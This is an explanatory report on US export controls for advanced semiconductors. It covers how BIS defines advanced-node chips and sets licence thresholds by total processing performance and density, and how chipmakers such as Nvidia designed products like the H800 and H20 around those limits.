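# Controls on ordering and exporting advanced chips: how the rules define, license and police small-node semiconductors

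## How an advanced chip is ordered, made and licensed for export

Controls on advanced chips are laws that let a government decide who may receive powerful semiconductors that come from its territory or depend on its technology. The United States has the widest-reaching controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them within the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian and dual-use goods. In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for shipments of certain advanced chips to China. It has since added more chips and countries, and since 19 November 2026 its licensing has also covered some computing power that customers rent from data centres abroad. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and China have their own controls.

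Orders for advanced chips pass through several companies, often in several countries, and the company that takes the order may know little about where the chip will end up. A legislator new to the subject might draft a much shorter rule, that no one may order sub-nanometre transistor components without authorisation, but this would put the whole control at the moment of ordering.

### From design to data centre

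A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit (IC), is many transistors made together on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. A large AI processor has tens of billions of them. Manufacturers call each generation of their technology a process node and give it a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm", but the number no longer matches the size of any part of the transistor.

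An order for an AI chip starts with a designer, a company such as Nvidia that draws up the circuit. The designer knows what the chip can do and which market it is meant for. It sends a design file to a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a silicon wafer, many copies at a time. Each copy, once cut out, is called a die.

The foundry knows which node it used but knows much less about the chip's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why when it issued its January 2025 rule for foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file even when the foundry can analyse it.

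Next, an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT) mounts one or more dies in a protective package with electrical connections and tests the result. For most leading AI chips, this step also adds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory placed beside the processor. Packaging can change how the law classifies the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security described a customer who orders a die with slightly fewer transistors than the number that would alert the foundry, then hires a separate OSAT to build it into a product above the control threshold. The foundry would handle only the die, so it might not notice unless it checked the transistor count with the OSAT. Some foundries, including the largest, also offer packaging, which gives them more information about the finished product but not about who will use it.

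Finished chips then go to companies that build them into circuit boards and servers. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia counts distributors and original design manufacturers (companies that build servers for others to sell or use) among its direct customers. It estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came ultimately from end customers in the United States and Europe. Even in lawful trade, then, the buyer on the invoice may be on a different continent from the user, so a customs officer or compliance clerk who sees only the invoice learns little about who will use the chips.

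The data-centre operator is the last company in the chain and the one best placed to see who uses the chips, because it holds the customer accounts. It may still not know every user, since a tenant may resell computing time or act for somebody else. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, a few years ago, US rules barred Chinese-headquartered firms from buying top AI chips but seemed to let them rent the same chips by the hour in neighbouring countries.

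TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, said in its annual report for 2024 that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits" what it can learn about downstream use. TSMC has an interest in making that point because it may face penalties, but BIS, which would impose them, gave much the same account of what foundries cannot see. TSMC had already notified the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a chip it made for a customer might have reached a restricted organisation.

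### Why so few companies can fill the order

TSMC is the largest foundry. According to its annual report, it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025 and sold none under its own name. The report puts TSMC's share of "Foundry 2.0" at 40%, up from 34% a year earlier. TSMC defines this category to include packaging, testing and most companies that both design and make non-memory chips, on old nodes as well as new. The 40% figure probably understates TSMC's share of leading-edge production, since 74% of its wafer revenue came from nodes of 7 nm and below.

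New companies cannot easily start making advanced chips. An advanced factory needs specialised machines, and TSMC reports that it depends on a limited number of equipment suppliers and buys some raw materials from a single source. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers it extremely hard to make a chip above the control thresholds without US technology, software or tools. This gives the US government leverage over factories that are mostly outside the United States, which explains why the rules rely so heavily on a few manufacturers. Inspecting a few foundries is also much less work than tracking every server in the world.

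Vetting is harder for TSMC's many smaller customers. Its ten largest customers brought in 78% of its 2025 revenue, and the other 524 brought in 22%. Vetting the ten well-known companies covers most of the revenue but doesn't catch a small or recently founded design firm that fronts for somebody else. BIS wrote much of its January 2025 rule with newer customers in mind.

### What triggers a licence

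US law mainly regulates the movement of goods, software and technology, and much less the placing of orders. Whoever ships an item must first determine whether the EAR covers it. The EAR covers goods of US origin, goods leaving the United States, and many goods made abroad with US content, technology or equipment. If the item is covered, whether it needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

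A company in Taiwan needs a licence to ship servers to China if they contain chips under 3A090.a, the entry on the US control list for the most powerful computing chips. The destination alone triggers this requirement, because China belongs to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The chip rules usually treat Macau the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 2026, also requires a licence for shipments of such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there, meaning movement to a user or place without authorisation. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) are exempt if the shipper files the required reports.

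If the same servers go to France, the destination may not trigger a licence requirement, but the shipper needs a licence because of the end user if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The shipper may also need one if the buyer is on the Entity List, a US list of organisations to which specified exports need a licence.

Even if the buyer is wholly French, the end use can make a licence necessary. The November 2026 rule requires one when the shipper knows that the chips are for a data centre that will supply a large volume of computing power to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. About 570 chips rated just under 21,000 TPP each would reach it.

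Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the EAR's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A shipper therefore cannot protect itself by not asking questions. If a foreign data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers, the shipper must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

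Anyone who needs a licence applies to BIS, and officials there and in other agencies judge the application under a licence review policy set in advance. Depending on the policy, they presume approval, presume denial, or decide case by case. A change in the review policy can matter as much as a change in the list of controlled chips. Some transactions also qualify for a licence exception, which allows the shipper to proceed without applying if it meets the exception's conditions.

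### Exports, reexports and transfers

The EAR distinguishes exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export sends an item out of the United States. A reexport sends an item subject to US law from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the user or use of such an item within a single foreign country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, subject to a list of conditions. It keeps the presumption of denial for reexports, so an H200 shipped from Taiwan to a Chinese buyer is treated differently from an identical one shipped to the same buyer from California. This difference is consistent with one of the conditions, which requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a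 sample of the chips before export.

Misjudging what counts as a reexport can lead to large penalties. Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS added a customer to the Entity List. Its compliance staff then treated the machines as foreign-made. BIS held that the test they had used to decide this does not appear in the EAR, and that the shipments from South Korea were unlicensed reexports of US goods. In February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

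Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats some changes in how chips are used as transfers that need a licence, even if the chips do not move. This applies when a foreign data centre that bought its chips lawfully starts to supply computing power above the threshold to a Chinese-headquartered company. A control that ended at delivery would not cover this change.

### The reasons the US government gives

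The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act directs BIS to control items that could serve military programmes threatening the United States or its allies, help spread weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons, or undermine US foreign policy, including the protection of human rights.

BIS bases its case for controlling chips on their use in AI. In the January 2025 rule, it said that advanced models can help design weapons of mass destruction, improve autonomous weapons and speed up military decisions. Training and running such models takes great processing power, so denying the chips should slow the military uses. BIS also cited surveillance and repression abroad, and in 2026 it added cyber-espionage and disinformation. This argument has several steps between a chip and a weapon, and the same chip serves ordinary business at each step. BIS partly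 acknowledges this in the November 2026 rule, which exempts computing power used for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to pick what to show people.

A second aim is to widen the American lead. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*, a legal commentary on the October 2022 rules, traces them to a speech by Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser. The United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The commentary also notes that the controls were unusual because the United States acted alone, targeted one country, and restricted essentially commercial goods far upstream of any weapon.

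By January 2026 the emphasis had shifted, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who oversees export controls, defended H200 sales to China in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) on the ground that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is hard to reconcile fully with Sullivan's aim, because wanting the largest possible lead is a reason to withhold even last year's chip, whereas wanting the world to build on American technology is a reason to sell it. Trade diplomacy also affects the controls. In late 2025, during negotiations with China, BIS suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations.

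An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the new term covers the same technologies and does not change earlier regulations. An "advanced SI semiconductor" in the November 2026 rule is therefore what earlier rules would have called an advanced AI chip, and the phrase does not imply that machines outperform people.

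### The main US rules since 2022

- **October 2022:** BIS required licences for chips above a performance threshold going to China, and restricted chipmaking equipment and supercomputers.
- **October 2023:** After learning that some chips below the threshold could train AI models nearly as well, BIS changed the performance test. It also extended licensing to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), to make rerouting harder.
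- **December 2024:** BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and extended its reach over foreign-made machines. It put more than 140 further organisations on the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.
- **January 2025:** BIS issued two rules in two days. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set up worldwide licensing, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The foundry rule, which made manufacturers presume that certain small-node chips are controlled, stayed in force.
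- **January 2026:** BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of H200-class and weaker chips from the United States to China and Macau, under conditions.
- **November 2026:** BIS brought rented computing power under licence, added the five countries with a higher diversion risk, tightened the foundry rule and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. This is an interim final rule, which means that it already binds companies while BIS takes public comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

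## Defining which chips count as small-node

A licence requirement applies to an item, so the rule must describe that item well enough for a compliance clerk to recognise it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) quotes the principle, which Congress included in the Export Control Reform Act, that controls work only with "a clear understanding both inside and outside the U.S. Government" of what they cover. The hypothetical ban on ordering "sub-nanometre transistor components" may not pass this test, because although a nanometre is an exact length, chipmakers mostly use the word in product names.

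### What the nanometres in a node name measure

Until the 1990s, a node name gave the approximate length of a feature on the chip, often the gate, which is the part of a transistor that switches the current on and off. Chipmakers kept cutting the number by about 30% each generation even when the improvement came from new materials or a new transistor shape, so the number became a marketing label.

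Engineers compare processes by their pitches instead. The gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, and the metal pitch is the distance between neighbouring wires in the tightest wiring layer. The figures below are approximate and come from makers' conference papers and outside analysts.

| Process | Transistor shape | Gate pitch | Tightest metal pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 20 nm | Planar (flat) | 90 nm | 64 nm |
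| TSMC 16 nm | Fin | 90 nm | 64 nm |
| TSMC 3 nm | Fin | 45–48 nm | 23 nm |
| Intel 18A (18 angstroms, or 1.8 nm) | Gate-all-around | 50 nm | 32 nm |

Neither pitch in TSMC's 3 nm process is close to 3 nm. When TSMC moved from 20 nm to 16 nm, it changed the shape of the transistor but kept both pitches the same. Intel's 18A has the smallest node number in the table but looser pitches than TSMC's 3 nm, partly because Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which freed room on the front.

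Node labels also overstate gains in transistor density. If the labels were actual lengths, going from 16 nm to 3 nm would multiply the transistors in a given area by (16/3)², or about 28. Published estimates put TSMC's 16 nm process at about 29 million transistors per square millimetre and its 3 nm process at about 200 million, which is a sevenfold increase, or about a quarter of the increase the labels imply.

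### Testing a ban on "sub-nanometre" components

If a court read the hypothetical ban literally, as a limit on physical size, the ban would stop no trade, because nobody sells transistors with gates less than one nanometre long. Gates in production chips are well over 10 nm long. The atomic pattern in a silicon crystal repeats every 0.54 nm, so a silicon part less than one nanometre across would be under two repeats wide. Laboratories have made gates this small with other materials. In 2022, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing reported a transistor with a 0.34 nm gate, made from the edge of a single sheet of graphene, over a channel of molybdenum disulphide.

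The same wording could also cover far too many chips. Many chips made since the late 2000s have a silicon oxide film less than a nanometre thick under the gate. If thickness counts as a dimension and the film counts as a component, the ban covers ordinary phone and laptop processors. A supplier trying to avoid the ban would argue that only gate length matters, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise because the text doesn't specify which part to measure or in which direction. Checking the dimensions would require cutting up a sample and examining it under an electron microscope.

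A court might prefer to read "sub-nanometre" as the trade does, as a maker's label. Makers have begun to name processes in angstroms, which are tenths of a nanometre. Intel's 18A is a "1.8 nm" process, and TSMC's announced A16 and A14 processes stand for 1.6 and 1.4 nm, so all three are above one nanometre. A 2022 roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec put the first label below one nanometre, A7, at about 2030 and A2 at about 2036. Even for A2, imec expected a metal pitch of 12 to 16 nm.

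If the ban covered only chips with sub-nanometre labels, it would do nothing for several years and would miss the chips that worry governments now. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips on processes it calls 4N and 4NP, so anyone could still order either. Once sub-nanometre labels arrive, a foundry could avoid the ban by choosing another name. Renaming is normal in the industry. In 2021 Intel relabelled an improved 10 nm process as "Intel 7", and SMIC, China's largest foundry, calls its 7 nm-class process "N+2", a name that includes no length.

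Relabelling a process doesn't change its transistor density, but the ban gives no density figure, so an official would have to choose one. The literal conversion, one transistor per square nanometre, equals a trillion transistors per square millimetre. That is about 5,000 times the density of TSMC's 3 nm process, so a workable limit would have to be far lower. A limit of 100 million per square millimetre would cover TSMC's processes at 5 nm and below. It would also cover most recent high-end phone processors, which are made on those processes and are as dense as AI chips.

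A supplier could get around a density rule by adding sparse or blank silicon to lower the die's average. Density already varies across a die, because logic packs more tightly than the circuits that handle input and output. The parties would also have to agree what counts as a transistor. In comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US industry's trade body, pointed out that chipmakers routinely add "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but help etching and polishing act evenly across the wafer. It asked BIS to leave them out of transistor counts. Even with an agreed definition, customers could buy more chips of a less dense kind.

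I would not call any of these readings absurd, but none gives the legislator what the draft seems to promise.

### Where the US definition draws the line

US regulators use the node as well, but they back it up with a test of the transistor's shape. In the January 2025 foundry rule the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its definition of an "advanced-node integrated circuit". A chip falls under it if it meets any of these criteria:

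- **Logic** (chips that process data): a non-planar transistor architecture, or a production node of 16/14 nanometres or less.
- **NAND** (flash memory, which keeps data without power): 128 layers or more.
- **DRAM** (a computer's working memory): a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die. These vias are vertical connections that run through the die, and makers use them to stack memory.

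In a planar transistor, current runs through a flat channel with the gate on top. As channels became shorter, these transistors leaked more current when switched off. Chipmakers responded by raising the channel into a thin fin, with the gate covering three sides. In the newest design, gate-all-around, the channel is a stack of thin sheets and the gate surrounds each one. Fin and gate-all-around transistors are both non-planar, so the US definition covers both. Some governments separately control the technology for making gate-all-around transistors.

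For the "16/14 nanometer node", BIS refers readers to a figure of industry "node ranges" in "More Moore", a 2016 white paper that is part of a technology roadmap from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. This part of the definition therefore relies on labels rather than a stated length, but it ties them to a specific edition of a document that a foundry's marketing department cannot revise.

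The shape test deals with most of the renaming problem, because a foundry that sold its 14 nm process as "17 nm" would still be making fins. SMIC's N+2 also uses fins, so the test covers it even though its name gives no nanometre figure. To avoid both tests, a maker has to go back to flat transistors on an older node, losing the speed and power savings that made the newer process worth buying. TSMC's 20 nm and 16 nm processes have the same pitches, but the shape test covers only the 16 nm process, which uses fins. The test also covers some chips that the label would leave out, such as those made on Intel's 22 nm process, where the company introduced fins.

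NAND needs its own measure because makers now add capacity mainly by stacking layers of cells, so node size is a poor guide to how advanced a chip is. Layer count is also useful because an outside laboratory can check it in a cross-section of the chip.

BIS uses the term "advanced-node integrated circuit" mostly to identify factories, and a chip does not need a licence merely because it meets the definition. Once a plant in China makes such chips, the EAR restricts what others may ship to it and what help US persons may give it. For orders placed with a foundry, BIS uses a narrower term, "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", which has the same 16/14 and non-planar tests but leaves out memory. A foundry must presume that such a chip belongs under 3A090.a unless it can show otherwise.

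### The DRAM limit that missed

In October 2022, BIS defined advanced DRAM as having an "18 nm half-pitch or below", half-pitch being half the distance between repeating lines on the chip. In December 2024, it replaced that phrase with measurable limits taken from the figures for 18 nm DRAM in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the IEEE project behind the "More Moore" paper. Relying on the roadmap caused a problem, and BIS had to correct the DRAM part of the new definition within weeks.

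The roadmap's cell area follows from the half-pitch. A DRAM cell holds one bit and, in the standard compact layout, measures two half-pitches by three. With a half-pitch of 18 nm, that makes 36 nm by 54 nm, or 0.00194 square micrometres. The roadmap's matching density was 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS wrote the two limits into the rule as a cell area "less than 0.0019" and a density "greater than 0.288".

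Actual chips were not built to that geometry. The Bureau of Industry and Security found from production data that memory the industry regarded as 18 nm had larger cells and lower density than the roadmap gave. It concluded that the roadmap figures rested on "a theoretical model", and in January 2025 it changed the limits to a cell area of 0.0026 square micrometres and a density of 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. Under the same geometry, a cell of that area implies a half-pitch of nearly 21 nm. Because area grows with the square of length, correcting an error of about 3 nm in the half-pitch meant raising the limit on cell area by more than a third.

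A DRAM chip with a cell area of 0.0023 square micrometres and a density of 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre was too coarse to count as advanced-node on either measure under the December limits, but counts on both under the January limits. Between the two rules, a factory in China making only chips like this one could have bought equipment without facing the advanced-node restrictions, though other controls might still have applied. BIS said that the December figures had left high-bandwidth memory and other advanced DRAM uses outside those restrictions, and that the correction brought in DRAM facilities the earlier definition had missed. The law firm Covington also described the change as an effective expansion of existing controls, although BIS presented it as a clarification of what it had originally meant.

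Companies had to comply with the mistaken December definition from 31 December 2024 and with the corrected one from 31 January 2025. BIS also corrected the unit in the note on how to calculate density from "gigabytes" to "gigabits", which are eight times smaller.

In the same correction, BIS added a limit on through-silicon vias to cover high-bandwidth memory that the cell-size limit could miss. Such memory gets its speed from stacking and from its many vertical connections, so a maker could build it from dies with fairly large cells. The density calculation also accounts for stacking, because BIS divides a stack's total capacity by its footprint. Eight dies of 0.1 gigabits per square millimetre each therefore come to 0.8 together, four times the limit.

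Oddly, the rule that dropped the roadmap's figures for DRAM also adopted the same roadmap series for logic. The risk is smaller for logic, because BIS takes only a label from the roadmap and the shape test catches most chips that a bad label would let through. DRAM had no such second test in December.

### A measure the foundry can check

A chip's performance is closer than its node to what the US government wants to control, but foundries struggle to judge performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore looked for technical facts that do not depend on the customer's word. It calls the node "immediately verifiable by the foundry", and it thinks a foundry and a packaging company can verify the transistor count by talking to each other.

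The transistor count also depends on the node. A foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. At the densities given earlier, a die of 100 square millimetres counts as about 2.9 billion transistors at 16 nm and about 20 billion at 3 nm. This can be well above the true number, since no design fills every space. BIS accepts the overestimate because if it is below the limit, the true number is too. In close cases, the foundry may run standard software on the design file to estimate the number of transistors actually drawn. If a package holds several dies, the foundry adds up the transistors only on dies made at 16/14 nm or below or with non-planar transistors.

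All this depends on the foundry being honest. Companies that sell chipmaking machines must also know whether a factory makes advanced-node chips, but they can't see its production line as the foundry can. In public comments, companies asked BIS to name the factories. BIS supported the idea, and in December 2024 it added organisations to the Entity List alongside its new equipment rules. It warned that exporters still had to look for red flags at factories it had not named.

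Another drawback of defining chips by node is breadth, since a node test cannot distinguish a television chip from a processor for training AI models. The 16 nm and 14 nm nodes are about ten years old, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* notes that phones, televisions and cars contain chips made on them. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors from the foundry presumption, arguing that they were unlikely to be used for AI training. By the area method, that would exempt 16 nm dies of up to about 340 square millimetres, but 3 nm dies of only up to about 50 square millimetres.

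Small dies can still be combined in packaging. As a fallback, the association offered a narrower version limited to chips without high-bandwidth memory or an equivalent capability, such as die-to-die connections. That seems a reasonable compromise for a television chip, but the foundry would then need to know what happens to the die after it leaves, and BIS was trying not to depend on that kind of knowledge.

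BIS left the node threshold unchanged in November 2026. The regulatory text quoted in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) still refers to the "16/14 nanometer node" or below. The node presumption dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware presents it as a new expansion to all chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the change leaves some designers with fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

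The definition now matters much more to those designers. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that TSMC will halt some orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, which leaves Chinese designers mostly with 28 nm and 40 nm, both planar processes. Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei Asia, adds that TSMC also held shipments to some designers outside China while it checked their compliance. TSMC has said only that it knows of the rules and will comply where they apply, so it is not yet clear how many ordinary consumer chips the checks affect.

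## Measuring a chip's computing power

Where a node test cannot separate AI processors from ordinary chips, the US control list classifies finished chips by how much arithmetic they can do. Entry 3A090 uses two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule still uses that entry to define which chips it covers.

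Both figures date from October 2023, when BIS published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The 2022 rule had counted trillions of "operations" per second without defining an operation, and companies complained that they couldn't calculate the number consistently.

### How to calculate the two figures

AI models consist largely of matrix multiplication. The chip multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running total, and repeats this trillions of times a second. BIS counts each of these multiply-accumulate steps as two operations, because makers' datasheets do the same. The formula is:

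TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the larger number being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest score, and if it has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

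Nvidia advertises its H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. BIS requires the figure for dense matrices, which is 1,979 trillion, or 989.5 MacTOPS. The H100's TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which excludes memory dies. The H100's die is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4.

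Nvidia built the H20 for China on a die of the same size, with much of the computing capacity turned off. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368 and its density is about 2.9.

### The thresholds

The table gives the limits in 3A090 and their effect on a shipment to China under the October 2023 rule. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more always belongs in the top row.

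| Entry | TPP | Performance density | Chip for data centres | Other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence | Notify BIS |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence | Outside 3A090 |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS | Outside 3A090 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS | Outside 3A090 |

"Notify BIS" refers to a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notifies BIS before the first shipment and waits 25 days while officials decide whether to object. The exception does not cover military users. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) reports that in April 2024 BIS split off a second exception, which requires no notice, for shipments to less sensitive countries on its list.

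The limits apply to each chip, but a server that contains one controlled chip is also controlled. A company asked BIS to exempt computers that contain a 3A090 chip, and BIS refused because exporters could then avoid the rule by installing the chip in a computer before shipping it. BIS does leave out some specialised machines, such as network routers and DNA sequencers, which it does not classify as general-purpose computers.

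The right-hand column of the table applies to chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres. BIS included this exclusion so that the rule would not catch more and more gaming hardware as technology improved. But the exclusion depends partly on how the maker presents its product, and buyers can put a gaming card to other uses. Nvidia intended the RTX 5090D V2 for Chinese gamers and 3D animators, but AI developers bought it too, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia în plină vizită a lui Jensen*, a Romanian report drawing on the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026.

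### Why the interconnect test failed

The October 2022 rule already used the figure of 4,800, but a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition made some sense, because engineers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips that must keep swapping results, and slow links leave them waiting. But a maker could avoid the licence requirement by keeping a chip below either threshold.

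Nvidia cut the link speed of its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, left the TPP at 4,992, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made the H800 from the H100, cutting the link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and leaving the TPP at 15,832, more than three times the limit.

Slower links did not hold developers back much, since programmers can arrange for a chip to send data while it calculates. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processor cores in each chip to manage communication, which left fewer for calculation, but V3 still came close to the leading American models of the time.

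In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed (the transfer-rate parameter) from the test in 3A090. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) lists the change. BIS caused some confusion by writing, in its replies to public comments, that it was retaining the parameter, but the revised 3A090 entry in the same document doesn't include it. Only 3A991, a much lighter control, still has a transfer-rate parameter.

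If BIS had removed the link test and kept the limit of 4,800, buyers could have ordered a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose a designer divides an H100 into four equal chips. Each has a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, and together they do the same arithmetic as the H100. But their density is still 19.4, so 3A090.a covers all four. To get below the 1,600 TPP floor, the designer would have to divide the H100 into ten, and ten small chips need more packaging and more links than one large chip.

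### Chips built for the 2023 limits

Nvidia had new designs ready within weeks, each just under a different threshold. The H20's TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 threshold. The L20's TPP is about 1,912, so its density had to be below 3.2, and it is 3.14. The L2's TPP is about 1,544, which is under 1,600, so its density does not matter.

Because of these limits, Nvidia used a full-size die for the H20, even though the chip has only 15% of the H100's computing power. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 escapes both parts of the entry only if its density is below 3.2, which requires at least 750 square millimetres of logic. At a TPP of 2,400, the density limit drops to 1.6, so the chip would need more than 1,500 square millimetres. Lithography machines can print only about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so the maker would have to join two dies.

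Antena 3 reports that Nvidia's sales in China came to just over $17 billion in fiscal 2025, mostly from the H20. The chip's memory and links help explain why customers still bought it.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |

After BIS dropped the link test, Nvidia could give the H20 the full link speed it had removed from the H800. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, since neither TPP nor density measures memory. The H200 likewise has the same TPP as the H100, although its memory is over 40% faster.

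### What TPP leaves out

BIS chose the 2023 limits with training in mind. Running a trained model, called inference, puts a different load on the chip. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory but does only about two operations with each one.

The H20 has 15% of the H100's computing power, but it can generate text faster for a single user because it reads from memory faster. With a model of 70 billion parameters at one byte each, an H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds per token to read the 70 gigabytes from memory and about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. The reading time limits it to about 57 tokens a second. The H100 needs about 21 milliseconds for the same reading, which limits it to about 48 tokens a second.

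The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users together, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. The H20 reaches the limit of its computing power at about 37 simultaneous requests, and the H100 overtakes it at about 45. With enough requests, the H100 could in principle produce nearly seven times as many tokens as the H20. This calculation leaves out the stored text of each conversation, which the chip must also read, making faster memory more valuable. The H20 was therefore a good inference chip within limits, but it was a poor substitute for an H100 in training.

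Inference also has a stage, called prefill, that depends more on computing power. Before answering, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once and uses each parameter for many tokens. Tom's Hardware reports that the export-compliant cards Chinese companies have been buying are useful mostly for simpler work of this kind. These cards have slower memory than the H20.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter, rather than by amending the published list, that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Intel reportedly told its Chinese customers that the new limit on memory bandwidth was 1,400 gigabytes a second. The RTX 5090D V2, released that August, had a memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes a second, down from 1,792 in the card it replaced.

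Memory became part of the published rules in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made chips eligible for case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their "total DRAM bandwidth" was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The definition covers memory inside and outside the chip's package. If a designer moves memory to the far side of a link, the applicant must still count its bandwidth, either in this total or in the separate figure for links, and must report both figures. BIS seems to have based these limits on existing products. It names AMD's MI325X as an example of an eligible chip, and the National Law Review puts that chip's TPP at 20,919, which is 81 below the limit.

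### The control on high-bandwidth memory

A Chinese company that designs its own processor still needs fast memory to go with it. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). US controls on AI hardware focused on processors until December 2024, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The Bureau of Industry and Security then added HBM to the control list as 3A090.c, reasoning that advanced AI models and supercomputers need its capacity and bandwidth.

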